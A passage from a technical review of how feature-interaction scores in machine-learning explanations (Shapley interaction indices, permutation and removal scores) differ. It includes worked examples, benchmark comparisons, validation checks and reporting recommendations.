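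With many features, the test can also find connections that do not exist. Xu and colleagues used a significance level of 0.01 in their simulations. Without a correction for the number of tests, about 50 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 features would pass by chance at that level if none interacted. The search may still put the two features in such a pair in separate groups.

Publishing the graph alongside the groups recovers some of the lost detail. The graph would show that x₁ and x₃ are not directly connected in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, and would show both interactions in x₁x₂ − x₃x₄. Adding the pairwise scores within each group would also show the signs of the interactions, and would add only three numbers for a group of three.

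## How the two approaches differ on the same predictors

Permutation-based and Shapley-based scores often disagree because analysts compute them with different rules for removing features or for different outputs. When both measure the prediction and remove features in the same way, their pair scores are versions of one formula and differ only in the choice of context.

### One formula for both families

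Let R be the set of all features except i and j. A pair's interaction score is then a weighted average of pairwise differences,

Σ_{T⊆R} w(T) × D_ij(T), with weights w(T) that sum to 1.

Interaction indices in game theory have this general form, as in *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007). *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) classifies these indices by their weights, for example by whether a context's weight depends only on the context's size.

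Joint permutation starts from the complete input. Under marginal removal, shuffling i and j together lowers the prediction by v(N) − v(R) on average. Shuffling i alone lowers it by v(N) − v(R ∪ {j}), and shuffling j alone by v(N) − v(R ∪ {i}). Subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect gives

−v(N) + v(R ∪ {i}) + v(R ∪ {j}) − v(R) = −D_ij(R).

All the weight is therefore on the context where every other feature is known.

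The pair's subset term, D_ij(∅), puts all the weight on the context where nothing else is known.

The Shapley interaction index gives each context of t features the weight t!(n−t−2)!/(n−1)!. There are C(n−2, t) contexts of that size, so their combined weight is 1/(n−1), which is the same for every t. Since t can take n−1 values, the weights sum to 1. The context R, where all other features are known, receives half the total weight when there are three features and about 1% when there are 100.

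Subset terms show what each choice includes. Every subset value v(S) is v(∅) plus the terms of all the subsets of S. In a pairwise difference, the terms that lack i or j cancel, which leaves

D_ij(T) = Σ_{W⊆T} m({i,j} ∪ W).

When no other features are known, the interaction between two features includes only the pair's own term. When all other features are known, it also includes every larger term that contains both features, at full weight. The Shapley interaction index includes these larger terms too, but divides a term of w features by w − 1. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues call these three results the pure, full and partial effects in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024). One of their examples is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with independent features that average zero. At (1,1,1), the pure effect for x₁ and x₂ is 1, the full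 effect is 2 and the partial effect is 1.5.

The choice of single-feature score determines the pair score. *Derivative of functions over lattices* notes that the recursive rule linking the Shapley interaction index to the Shapley value also works for other importance indices. The rule gives D_ij(R) when applied to v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the score in EXPLAIN, and D_ij(∅) when applied to v({i}) − v(∅).

### Three predictors side by side

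The table shows the formula applied to three small predictors. The inputs of OR and XOR (exclusive or) are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and AND has a baseline of zeros. The removal score, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), is the effect of removing feature i from the complete input.

| | x₁ OR x₂ at (1,1) | x₁ XOR x₂ at (1,0) | x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change, v(N) − v(∅) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
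| Removal score, each feature | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sum of removal scores | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value, each feature | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Pair interaction, nothing else known | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pair interaction, Shapley index | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pair interaction, all others known | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

OR and XOR have only two features, so the interaction has only one context and both families must give the pair the same interaction value. The two families still give different values to the single features.

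For XOR, the expected prediction is 1/2 until both inputs are known, when it becomes 1. Removing either input therefore lowers the prediction by 1/2, and removing the other as well doesn't lower it further because it is already at its average. Each removal score of 1/2 is correct, but the two scores sum to 1, twice the total change in the prediction. The Shapley value splits the total change of 1/2 equally, giving each input 1/4, although no single removal from the complete input changes the prediction by 1/4.

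The sum of removal scores counts each subset term once for every feature in the subset, so it exceeds the total change by (|W| − 1) × m(W), summed over all subsets W with at least two features. This excess is −1/4 for OR, 1/2 for XOR and 2 for the three-feature AND. Removal scores are therefore unsuitable as shares of a prediction unless the interactions cancel.

For the AND, the two families also give different values for the pair's interaction, which depends on x₃. An analyst who reports only one of the three numbers has made a choice about x₃, whether or not they say so.

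Real models show the same dependence on context. Fumagalli and colleagues explained how a language model scores the sentiment of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". With no other words known, "but" lowered the score. Its Shapley value and removal score were both positive, because "but" had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

A boosted tree model of Californian house prices showed a similar pattern. Median income alone explained almost none of the variance in the model's predictions across the data set, so an analyst who tested it by itself might have dropped it. But it explained a lot of the variance when its interactions were included, particularly those with latitude and longitude.

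### When averaging hides an interaction

Let f = z₁z₂(1 − 2z₃), explained at (1,1,1) with a baseline of zeros. The subset value is 1 when only features 1 and 2 are known, −1 when all three are known, and 0 otherwise. The interaction of features 1 and 2 is then

- D₁₂(∅) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when feature 3 is removed
- D₁₂({3}) = −1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −1 when feature 3 is known.

The Shapley interaction index gives each context a weight of 1/2, so it is 0 for features 1 and 2. Ranking pairs by the magnitude of this index would put this pair last, although its interaction is nonzero in every context. The index is −1 for each of the other two pairs, and the triple's term is −2, so a reader could tell from a fuller list of scores that feature 3 reverses the interaction.

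The majority function discussed earlier has the same problem, and *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) extends the example to predictors that return 1 when at least k of n features are present. The pairwise difference is +1 when exactly k − 2 other features are present and −1 when exactly k − 1 are. The Shapley interaction index gives these two context sizes equal weight, so the differences cancel and the index is zero for every k from 2 to n − 1. The Banzhaf interaction index is usually nonzero, and its sign depends on k. According to the paper's formula, the sign changes at 2k = n + 3, but counting the contexts gives 2k = n + 1.

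Measuring a pair's interaction in a fixed context can miss it. Suppose an input has ten features, and the predictor outputs 1 if at least three are known and 0 otherwise. With none of the other eight features known, a pair can't bring the output to 1, so its interaction is 0. With all eight known, the output is already 1, so the interaction is again 0. The Shapley interaction index is also 0. Yet the pair interacts in 36 of its 256 contexts, positively in the 8 where one other feature is known and negatively in the 28 where two are known. The Banzhaf interaction index is (8 − 28)/256, or about −0.08.

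One remedy is to report positive and negative effects separately. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) does this with synergy and redundancy for each pair of 26 attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Synergy was larger in 204 of the 325 pairs and redundancy in the other 121. The same idea is easy to apply to contexts. In the sign-changing example, the positive and negative parts of the average would be reported as +1/2 and −1/2 instead of 0.

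Another option is to measure variance, where effects of opposite sign cannot cancel. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) keeps or drops features inside a neural network at random, then calculates the share of the variance in behaviour that single-feature effects don't explain. In the sign-changing example, if each feature is known with probability 1/2, that share is 3/4. Pair terms account for two thirds of it and the triple for the rest. This shows that interactions dominate the predictor, but it doesn't identify the pair whose average was zero.

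### When a single context hides an interaction

Oh used a function that makes the opposite problem easy to see. It returns 4x₁x₂ if x₅ is above 0.5, and x₁ otherwise, with independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 0.9. The interaction of x₁ and x₂ depends on whether x₅ is known, and on its value:

| | x₅ = 0.2 | x₅ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else known | 0.32 | 0.32 |
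| All others known | 0 | 0.64 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.16 | 0.48 |

When x₅ is 0.2, the predictor ignores x₂, so zero is the right answer for this instance. The two features interact strongly when x₅ is above 0.5, so the zero does not mean that the predictor never combines them. In the context with nothing else known, the score of 0.32 mixes both cases, so we cannot use it to tell an instance with no interaction from one with an interaction of 0.64.

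Oh included this function in a direct comparison of the two approaches. His pair score is the pairwise difference with all other features known, averaged over 200 rows of background data. He compared it with k-SII of order 2, which used 100 rows and whose pair scores equal the Shapley interaction index. The test used seven functions of eight features with known interactions, including an XOR, a three-way product and a function with two separate pairs.

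When the true function served as the predictor, both methods were almost perfect. The average precision, meaning the share of the top-ranked pairs that really interact, was 0.998 for Oh's score and 1.000 for k-SII. On models trained on noisy data, the gap widened:

| Predictor | Oh's score, all others known | k-SII, averaged over contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.94 |
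| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Oh attributes the difference mainly to sampling noise, which can hide weak interactions when a function has several. The choice of context probably explains some of it too. In about half the instances, x₅ is below 0.5, so the score for x₁ and x₂ should be zero when all other features are known. If the benchmark still counts x₁ and x₂ as an interacting pair there, Oh's score will usually miss that pair, which is one of the function's three. That would reduce the average precision across the seven functions by about 0.024, compared with a total gap of 0.03 for boosted trees and 0.09 for the neural network.

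The AUROC results also fit this explanation. AUROC is the chance that an interacting pair scores above a non-interacting one, with ties counting as half. On the true functions, where there is no model error, Oh's score had an AUROC of 0.990 and k-SII had 1.000. If Oh's score were exactly zero for x₁ and x₂ in half the instances, its AUROC would be about 0.988. Precision could still be high if the software happened to break these ties in favour of the right pair. If this explanation is right, the benchmark penalized Oh's score for correctly giving zero at instances where the two features don't interact.

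The stability comparison is also hard to interpret. When Oh repeated the explanations with new background data, scores for true pairs varied by 27% of their mean for his method and 31% for k-SII. If the repeats kept the same settings, k-SII had half as many rows as his method, and doubling them could well have made it the more stable of the two.

### Context, measured quantity and refitting

Breiman's measures differ from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's in more than their context. They use losses instead of predictions, and his reruns also refit the model. People often treat these differences as a package, but any combination is possible:

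| Method | Other features | Quantity measured | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | All known | Prediction | Fixed |
| iBreakDown's net interaction | None known | Prediction | Fixed |
| Shapley values by random draws (2010) | Averaged | Prediction | Fixed |
| Shapley values by refitting (2009) | Averaged | Prediction | Refitted |
| Permutation importance, Ishwaran's A | All known | Loss | Fixed |
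| SAGE | Averaged | Loss | Fixed |
| iLOCO | All known | Loss | Refitted |

SAGE, which Fumagalli and colleagues include in their framework, applies Shapley averaging to a model's expected loss. Leave-one-covariate-out trains a new model without a feature and records the change in prediction error. *iLOCO* (2025) extends this method to pairs of features and provides confidence intervals for their interactions. iLOCO therefore differs from a Shapley interaction index in all three ways, so if the two disagree, we cannot tell which difference is the cause.

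Switching from predictions to losses can create an interaction. For example, if f = z₁ + z₂ is evaluated at (1,1) with a baseline of zeros, the four predictions are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the pairwise difference is 0. If the true value is 2, the squared errors are 4, 1, 1 and 0. Knowing either feature reduces the error by 3, while knowing both reduces it by 4, so the interaction in error reduction is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. It is also −2 for any other true value. The predictor is additive, but the first feature reduces the squared error by more than the second does. With absolute error, the interaction is 0 when the true value is 2, so the result also depends on the loss function.

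A loss-based score is therefore suitable for finding out how two features jointly affect accuracy, but not for showing that the predictor combines them.

After refitting, the score describes the new predictor rather than the original, as the earlier example of two identical variables showed. Explaining a prediction that the original predictor has already made therefore requires keeping that predictor fixed.

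The choice of removal rule also affects what can cause a gap between a feature's effect when no other features are known and its effect when all the others are known. Under marginal removal, such a gap requires an interaction in the predictor, but under conditional removal, correlation alone can produce a large gap. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a correctly specified linear model to data from a function of three features, with a fourth that had no effect. When the correlation between all features was 0.9, conditional removal gave all four features equally high effects when no others were known. The effects were small when all the others were known, because those features already supplied most of the information.

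### Cost in model calls

Testing one pair of features in one context takes four subset values, regardless of the total number of features, n. Testing a group of s features in one context takes 2ˢ values. Testing every pair with all other features known takes 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 values, because pairs share the value for the complete input and the values with one feature removed.

| Subset values needed | 10 features | 30 features | 100 features |
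|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, one context | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Every pair, one context | 56 | 466 | 5,051 |
| Every pair, all contexts | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 1.27 × 10³⁰ |

With ten features and 100 random rows per subset value, testing every pair with all other features known takes 5,501 predictions, while testing them in all contexts takes 102,301. Both totals include a single prediction for the complete input, which needs no random rows. For ten features or fewer, computing all contexts is usually worthwhile because the same values give the pure, full and averaged effects and show how much each interaction varies across contexts.

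Sampling makes the comparison closer for larger inputs. Oh reduced the cost of his method by first testing each feature against all the others as a group:

v(N) − v(N∖{i}) − v({i}) + v(∅).

This difference is the removal score of feature i minus its effect when known alone, and it equals the sum of all interaction terms that contain i. These terms can cancel, so Oh computes the difference for each background row and averages the absolute values. In the earlier example where x₃ selects between x₁ and x₂, the ordinary average for x₃ at (1,1,1) is 0, but the average absolute value is 1/4.

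Oh then tested pairs among only the 12 highest-scoring features. In simulations with five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features, this screening never dropped an interacting feature. With 50 features, it cut the running time from 41 seconds to 4 and found just as many of the true pairs. k-SII, which must have been approximated at that size, took 2.4 seconds and found 79% of the pairs, compared with 71% for Oh's method. Fixing the context reduces the number of subset values needed for an exact answer, but a good estimator of the averaged index can still be faster.

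### Which approach answers which question

Fumagalli and colleagues suggest making four choices before picking a method: whether to explain one prediction or the whole model, whether to score features singly, jointly or as interactions, how to fill in removed features, and how much of the higher-order interactions to include. The last choice separates the two families and depends on what the analyst wants to know.

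The joint removal effect, v(N) − v(N∖G), measures what is lost when a group of features G is unavailable. For OR at (1,1), removing one input leaves v unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 1/4. Shapley values would be misleading here, because each input receives 1/8 even though removing it alone has no effect. In the three-feature AND, removing two inputs lowers v by 1, but their Shapley values sum to only 2/3. The calculation should use the existing predictor if it will stay in use, and a refitted one if the developers will train a replacement without the missing features. If they care about accuracy, it should measure prediction loss across many cases.

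Shapley values are the better choice for sharing credit among features, because they always add up to the total change and give equal credit to features with the same effects. For XOR, each input gets 1/4. An analyst who also wants to assign credit to pairs needs an index whose values also add up to the total change, such as n-Shapley values or Shapley–Taylor.

The pairwise difference measures whether two features modify each other's effect in a given context. If the record is complete, the context is all the other features, and the difference is D_ij(R). If a doctor has only three test results, the context should contain only those three. The Shapley interaction index is broader and measures how the two features interact on average as other information arrives.

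## Checking an interaction before relying on it

A nonzero interaction score can come from the output scale, correlated features, random sampling or a software fault, as well as from the predictor. When two attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first confirming that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their removal rules and measuring each method's error against a run with more samples. Only a disagreement that remains after these steps is worth interpreting. The same order works for a single interaction score, with two more checks at the end. The checks are still needed when two methods agree, because both can have the same fault.

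### Output scale and removal rule

The first check is to repeat the calculation on another output scale, which exposes interactions that come only from converting log-odds to probabilities.

Suppose a model's predicted risk is 0.1 when neither of two features is known, 0.2 when only the first is known, 0.3 when only the second is known and 0.6 when both are known. Knowing the first feature always doubles the risk, and knowing the second always triples it. The pairwise difference is +0.2 for the probability, 0 for its logarithm and about +0.44 for the log-odds. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines the absence of an interaction separately for each of these scales.

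The conversion from probabilities to log-odds has to come before any averaging over background rows, which are the data rows that supply values for removed features. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.7, which has log-odds of 0.85, but the log-odds of 0.5 and 0.9 average 1.10. Converting after averaging can therefore make a model that is additive in log-odds appear to have an interaction.

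The second check is to recompute the score under a different removal rule. A score that is clearly nonzero under conditional removal but zero under marginal removal probably reflects correlation rather than interaction. If the score appears only under marginal removal, the analyst should check whether it depends on implausible inputs. It may still be a real interaction, because conditional removal can hide one.

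Oh tested how much this choice matters by drawing values for removed features from the 20, 50 or 200 training rows closest to the instance. He measured closeness on the two features most correlated with the one he was testing. The new importance rankings had a Kendall rank correlation (where 1 means the same order) of 0.80–0.82 with the marginal rankings for medical insurance data, but only 0.47–0.58 for Californian house prices. Strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, changed most.

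In a simulation with one interacting pair, one of the two features had a correlation of 0.8 with a third feature. Conditional draws ranked the true pair first in 79% of explanations of a random forest and 84% of explanations of boosted trees, and marginal draws did better. Oh uses marginal draws by default but recommends reporting results from both when features are strongly correlated.

### Sampling error

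The third check is whether an estimate is precise enough to establish the sign of an interaction. Suppose an analyst estimates the Shapley interaction index of income and debt in a model that predicts loan default, using 400 sampled pairwise differences with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√400 = 0.025, so the 95% interval is 0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or −0.019 to 0.079. The interval includes zero, so the true average could be negative.

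Taking 16 times as many samples reduces the standard error to a quarter. If the mean and standard deviation stay the same, 6,400 differences give an interval of 0.018 to 0.042, which excludes zero. At four predictions per difference, this takes 25,600 model calls instead of 1,600.

Testing all 45 pairs among ten features makes chance findings more likely, so the intervals need to be wider. The Bonferroni correction widens them by raising the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 3.26. The interval for income and debt becomes 0.010 to 0.050, which still excludes zero.

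Under marginal removal, sharing one background row among all four predictions keeps noise from creating an interaction, but noise can still create one in SHAP-IQ and other estimators that reuse samples across pairs. The simplest way to measure the error of these estimators is to repeat the whole calculation with new samples. Thies and colleagues derived an exact formula for the variance of one such estimator, and the formula holds however the known sets are sampled.

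The choice of background rows adds error too. Oh repeated his explanations with new background rows on six data sets and six types of model. He measured how much a feature's interaction with all the others varied, relative to the feature's total effect. The typical variation was 25% with 10 rows, 8% with 100 and 3% with 500. With 100 rows, an interaction that makes up a tenth of a feature's effect is therefore hardly larger than the noise. These figures exclude the effect of retraining, which could produce a model with a different interaction.

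### Spread across contexts

A precisely estimated average can still hide interactions of opposite sign, as in the earlier example where a third feature reverses the interaction. The fourth check is therefore to examine D_ij(S) separately in different contexts. The differences already sampled are often enough to do this without further model calls.

The standard deviation of the individual draws combines variation between contexts with variation between background rows. For x₁ OR x₂ at (1,1), the difference is −1 with the background row (0,0) and 0 with the other three possible rows. If the four rows are equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.43, all of it from the background rows, because a predictor of two features has only one context for the pair. The analyst should therefore average over the same rows within each context before comparing contexts. Grouping the contexts by whether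 a third feature is known can then show whether that feature reverses the interaction.

### Known interactions and an additive control

The last check is to run the same software and settings on functions with known interactions, including an additive function that has none. A nonzero interaction score on the additive function, or a missed interacting pair on another, indicates a problem with the removal rule, the estimator or the code. *CUBE* (2025) notes that the shapiq library provides benchmarks with exact interaction scores.

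Oh's benchmark of known functions also included an additive one, which has no interactions. When that function was the predictor, both his method and k-SII gave every pair a score of zero. For random forests trained on noisy data from it, the largest score was 0.07 standard deviations of the model's output for his method and 0.04 for k-SII. For neural networks, the largest scores were 0.02 and 0.01. Since both methods were exact on the function itself, most of these scores probably describe small interactions that the models learned from noise. Scores of similar size in a forest trained on real data are therefore poor evidence of an interaction in the process that generated the data.

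A measure that passes the test on simple functions can still do poorly on trained models. Friedman's H-statistic measures how much of two features' joint effect across a data set comes from their interaction. It ranked the true pairs first when the predictors were Oh's functions or random forests, but its precision fell to 0.54 for boosted trees and 0.15 for neural networks.

An analyst can also add a known interaction to the real predictor. Under marginal removal, adding c·x_i·x_j to the output should raise the pair's score by the average of c(x_i − z_i)(x_j − z_j) over the background rows z and leave every other pair's score unchanged. If both features equal 1, c is 1 and the background values are independent fair bits, the score should rise by 1/4. This tests the estimator with the actual number of features and amount of noise.

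### Classifying how a feature acts

An interaction score can pass all these checks and still leave open how the features work together. Oh's case-based taxonomy addresses this by assigning one label to each feature in a prediction. It uses three effects, which take four predictions per background row:

- the feature's effect alone, A = v({i}) − v(∅)
- its effect in context, B = v(N) − v(N∖{i})
- the effect of the remaining features, C = v(N∖{i}) − v(∅).

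The interaction effect is B − A. By default, the smallest relevant effect, τ, is a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output, and the relative threshold κ is 0.1. The first rule that fits determines the label:

| Label | Rule | What the other features do |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both no larger than τ in size | The feature has no relevant effect |
| Standalone | B − A is no larger than τ, or than κ times the larger of A and B | Leave its effect unchanged |
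| Reversed | A and B both exceed τ in size and have opposite signs | Reverse its effect |
| Amplified | B is larger than A in size | Strengthen its effect |
| Redundant | C has the same sign as A and is at least half the size of B − A | Weaken its effect but replace at least half of what is lost |
| Gated | No other rule fits | Weaken or switch off its effect without replacing it |

The earlier cases, x₁ OR x₂ at (1,1) and x₁ AND x₂ at (1,0), have the same interaction score but differ in C, the effect of the remaining features. In both, x₁ has A = 1/4 and B = 0. C is +1/4 in the OR, so x₁ is redundant, and −1/4 in the AND, so x₁ is gated.

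In one of Oh's functions, 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂, the direction of x₁'s effect depends on x₂. If both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the output rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of x₁, but when x₂ is 0.9, it falls by 0.7 per unit.

To allow for sampling error, Oh resamples the background rows 300 times and reports the most common label with its frequency. He also uses 95% intervals, so a feature counts as standalone if the interval for B − A includes zero.

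One test of the labels used functions where the formula and the instance determine the right label. Overall accuracy was 86–88% with random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. The labels were correct for 100% of reversed cases, 98% of amplified cases and 97% of standalone cases, but only 76% of gated cases and 74% of redundant ones.

Oh also assigned labels using only the k-SII scores of x₁ and its pair with x₂. Overall accuracy was 49–50%, with 0% on both gated and redundant cases. The zeros exaggerate the difference, because choosing "redundant" whenever the two labels could not be told apart would have identified the redundant cases. When he applied the taxonomy's rules to k-SII scores and used the scores of all other features to estimate C, accuracy rose to 84–91%, depending on the model and the exact rule. The improvement therefore comes from comparing the three effects, not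 from his way of estimating them.

In another test, labels from trained models matched the labels from the true functions in 95% of cases. Agreement was 60–70% when the threshold τ was a tenth of its default value and 97% when it was twice the default. A larger threshold also ignores more small differences between a model and the true function, so higher agreement doesn't mean that the threshold is better. A low label frequency was a useful warning of an incorrect label, since the frequency averaged 0.98 for correct labels and 0.78 for incorrect ones.

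In a forest that predicts medical insurance charges, separating the effects shows that smoking raised the predicted charge more for some smokers than for others. Smoking alone added about $18,800. The interaction effect averaged +$7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30, though there were only seven of them, and −$8,804 for other smokers. With the interaction included, smoking therefore added about $26,000 in the first group and $10,000 in the second.

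Oh checked the in-context effect by switching each person's smoking status, and found a correlation of 0.96. This is weak confirmation, because replacing a yes-or-no feature with background values either leaves it unchanged or switches it. So for each person, the in-context effect is the effect of switching multiplied by the share of background rows with the other smoking status.

### What the labels cannot identify

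A feature's label does not show which feature it interacts with, or whether the interaction involves more than two features. Finding the partner still requires pairwise scores. In the earlier example where x₃ selects between x₁ and x₂, x₃ is also labeled inactive at (1,1,1) because its interactions cancel within the total effect.

The labels describe how the trained model uses a feature, which may differ from how the feature relates to the outcome. When one feature was a near-copy of another, boosted trees relied mainly on one of them, and the taxonomy labelled the copy inactive rather than redundant in 72% of instances. Oh did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether the labels help people make decisions.

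### Perceived clarity and better decisions

An audit of Shapley explanations suggests that people's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to its usefulness. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from data on maternal health, credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud, and logistic regressions and boosted trees made the predictions.

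Participants decided whether each case was a risk. They saw the model's score, the case's feature values and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. They then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and the explanation as clear or confusing. Explanations were assigned randomly and blindly, and every variant used the same display.

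The eight variants differed in how they filled in removed features. The results below are odds ratios. For clarity, a value above 1 means higher odds of a clear rating than for the average explanation. For confidence and accuracy, it means higher odds of greater confidence or a correct decision than with no explanation.

| Variant | Values for removed features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
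| Zero baseline | Zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | Feature averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | Uniform draws | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | Draws from whole rows | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Joint-marginal | A separate draw for each feature | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | Draws from rows similar to the case | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | Altered inputs that reach a target prediction | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
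| Filtered conditional | Draws from rows with predictions in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants rated joint-marginal explanations clearest, although this variant breaks every link between features and so produces many implausible inputs. Its lead over several other variants was within the margin of error. No variant reliably improved accuracy. For joint-marginal explanations, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 for the accuracy odds ratio, so the results are consistent with either a moderate benefit or a small harm.

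Conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline explanations raised confidence the most, again without a detectable gain in accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Greater confidence is consistent with that bias, but the reported results don't show whether explanations made people more likely to follow wrong predictions.

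Common technical measures of explanation quality did not predict clarity or confidence either. Participants found the filtered conditional variant confusing, even though it concentrated its scores on the fewest features, which people often assume makes an explanation easier to read.

In the audit's comparison of removal rules, some differences in the ratings may come from approximation error. To get explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the Shapley values. The networks' top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation in 90% of cases for the zero baseline, but only 63% for conditional removal and 53% for counterfactual removal.

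The audit also didn't show interaction scores, so we can't tell from it whether they would improve decisions. It was harder to help people judge real cases in the audit than to help the 122 students in the experiment predict a model's output. A developer who expects interaction scores to help reviewers should compare the accuracy of reviewers who see the scores with that of reviewers who don't.

### Confidence intervals across a population

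Confidence intervals in the literature on Shapley values may not apply to a single prediction. Gnasso, for example, developed intervals for conditional Shapley importance, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the predictor's output across a population.

The method computes the squared error (f(x) − v(S))² for each instance and each set S of known features, averages it over instances, and uses Shapley weights to divide the reduction in error among the features. If f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the features are independent and standard normal, their importances are 4 and 1.

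Estimating v(S) from random draws makes the squared error too large on average, because it adds the variance of the sampling noise. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, estimates v(S) from each, and multiplies the two errors instead of squaring one. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it doesn't bias the product. The standard error is the standard deviation of these products across n instances, divided by √n.

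In simulations with 500 instances and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91–96% of runs. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, this coverage fell to 73% and 68%, and a larger sample did not fix it. Gnasso recommends grouping such features or estimating the standard error by resampling. When the method assumed the wrong form of dependence, coverage for the affected pair was 80% and 88%.

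A valid interval also applies only to the removal rule used to compute it. In another simulation, a feature that the predictor did not use, but that was correlated with one it did, had an importance of 1.28 under conditional removal and 0 under marginal removal. The conditional intervals correctly excluded zero in all 60 runs, but this does not show that the predictor uses the feature.

These intervals cover single features, not pairs, and they depend on variation between instances, so they give no margin of error for one person's prediction. The relevant uncertainty for an interaction in one prediction comes from sampling the contexts and background rows, as in the loan example.

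### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions, though it is not an agreed standard. Three items define the question: the model and its output, the features and any grouping, and the baseline or background data. Four describe the method: the removal rule, the sampling strategy, the axioms the method satisfies, and the approximation error with its random seeds. The last three cover evidence: a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that might apply. One sanity check is to randomize the model's weights and recompute the scores; if they hardly change, they do not depend on what the model learned.

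The checklist covers single-feature scores, so a report of an interaction also needs the index and its highest order. For the loan example, the essential details could be:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Output scale | Probability of default, with the log-odds result alongside |
| Removal rule | Marginal draws, with one row shared by all four predictions |
| Background data | 1,000 random rows from the training data |
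| Index and order | Shapley interaction index for pairs, order 2 |
| Model calls | 25,600 for this pair |
| Uncertainty | Estimate 0.030, 95% interval 0.018 to 0.042, before correcting for 45 pairs |

The report should also give the range across contexts, and any result that changed under another scale or removal rule.

Scores from an exact algorithm still need a stated uncertainty. In one example, Sarpong and Commey explain a credit-risk model using Tree SHAP with 1,000 background rows, and they describe the explanation as having no sampling error. That is true for those rows, but a different sample of 1,000 would give somewhat different scores. Repeating the calculation with several samples would show how much the scores vary.
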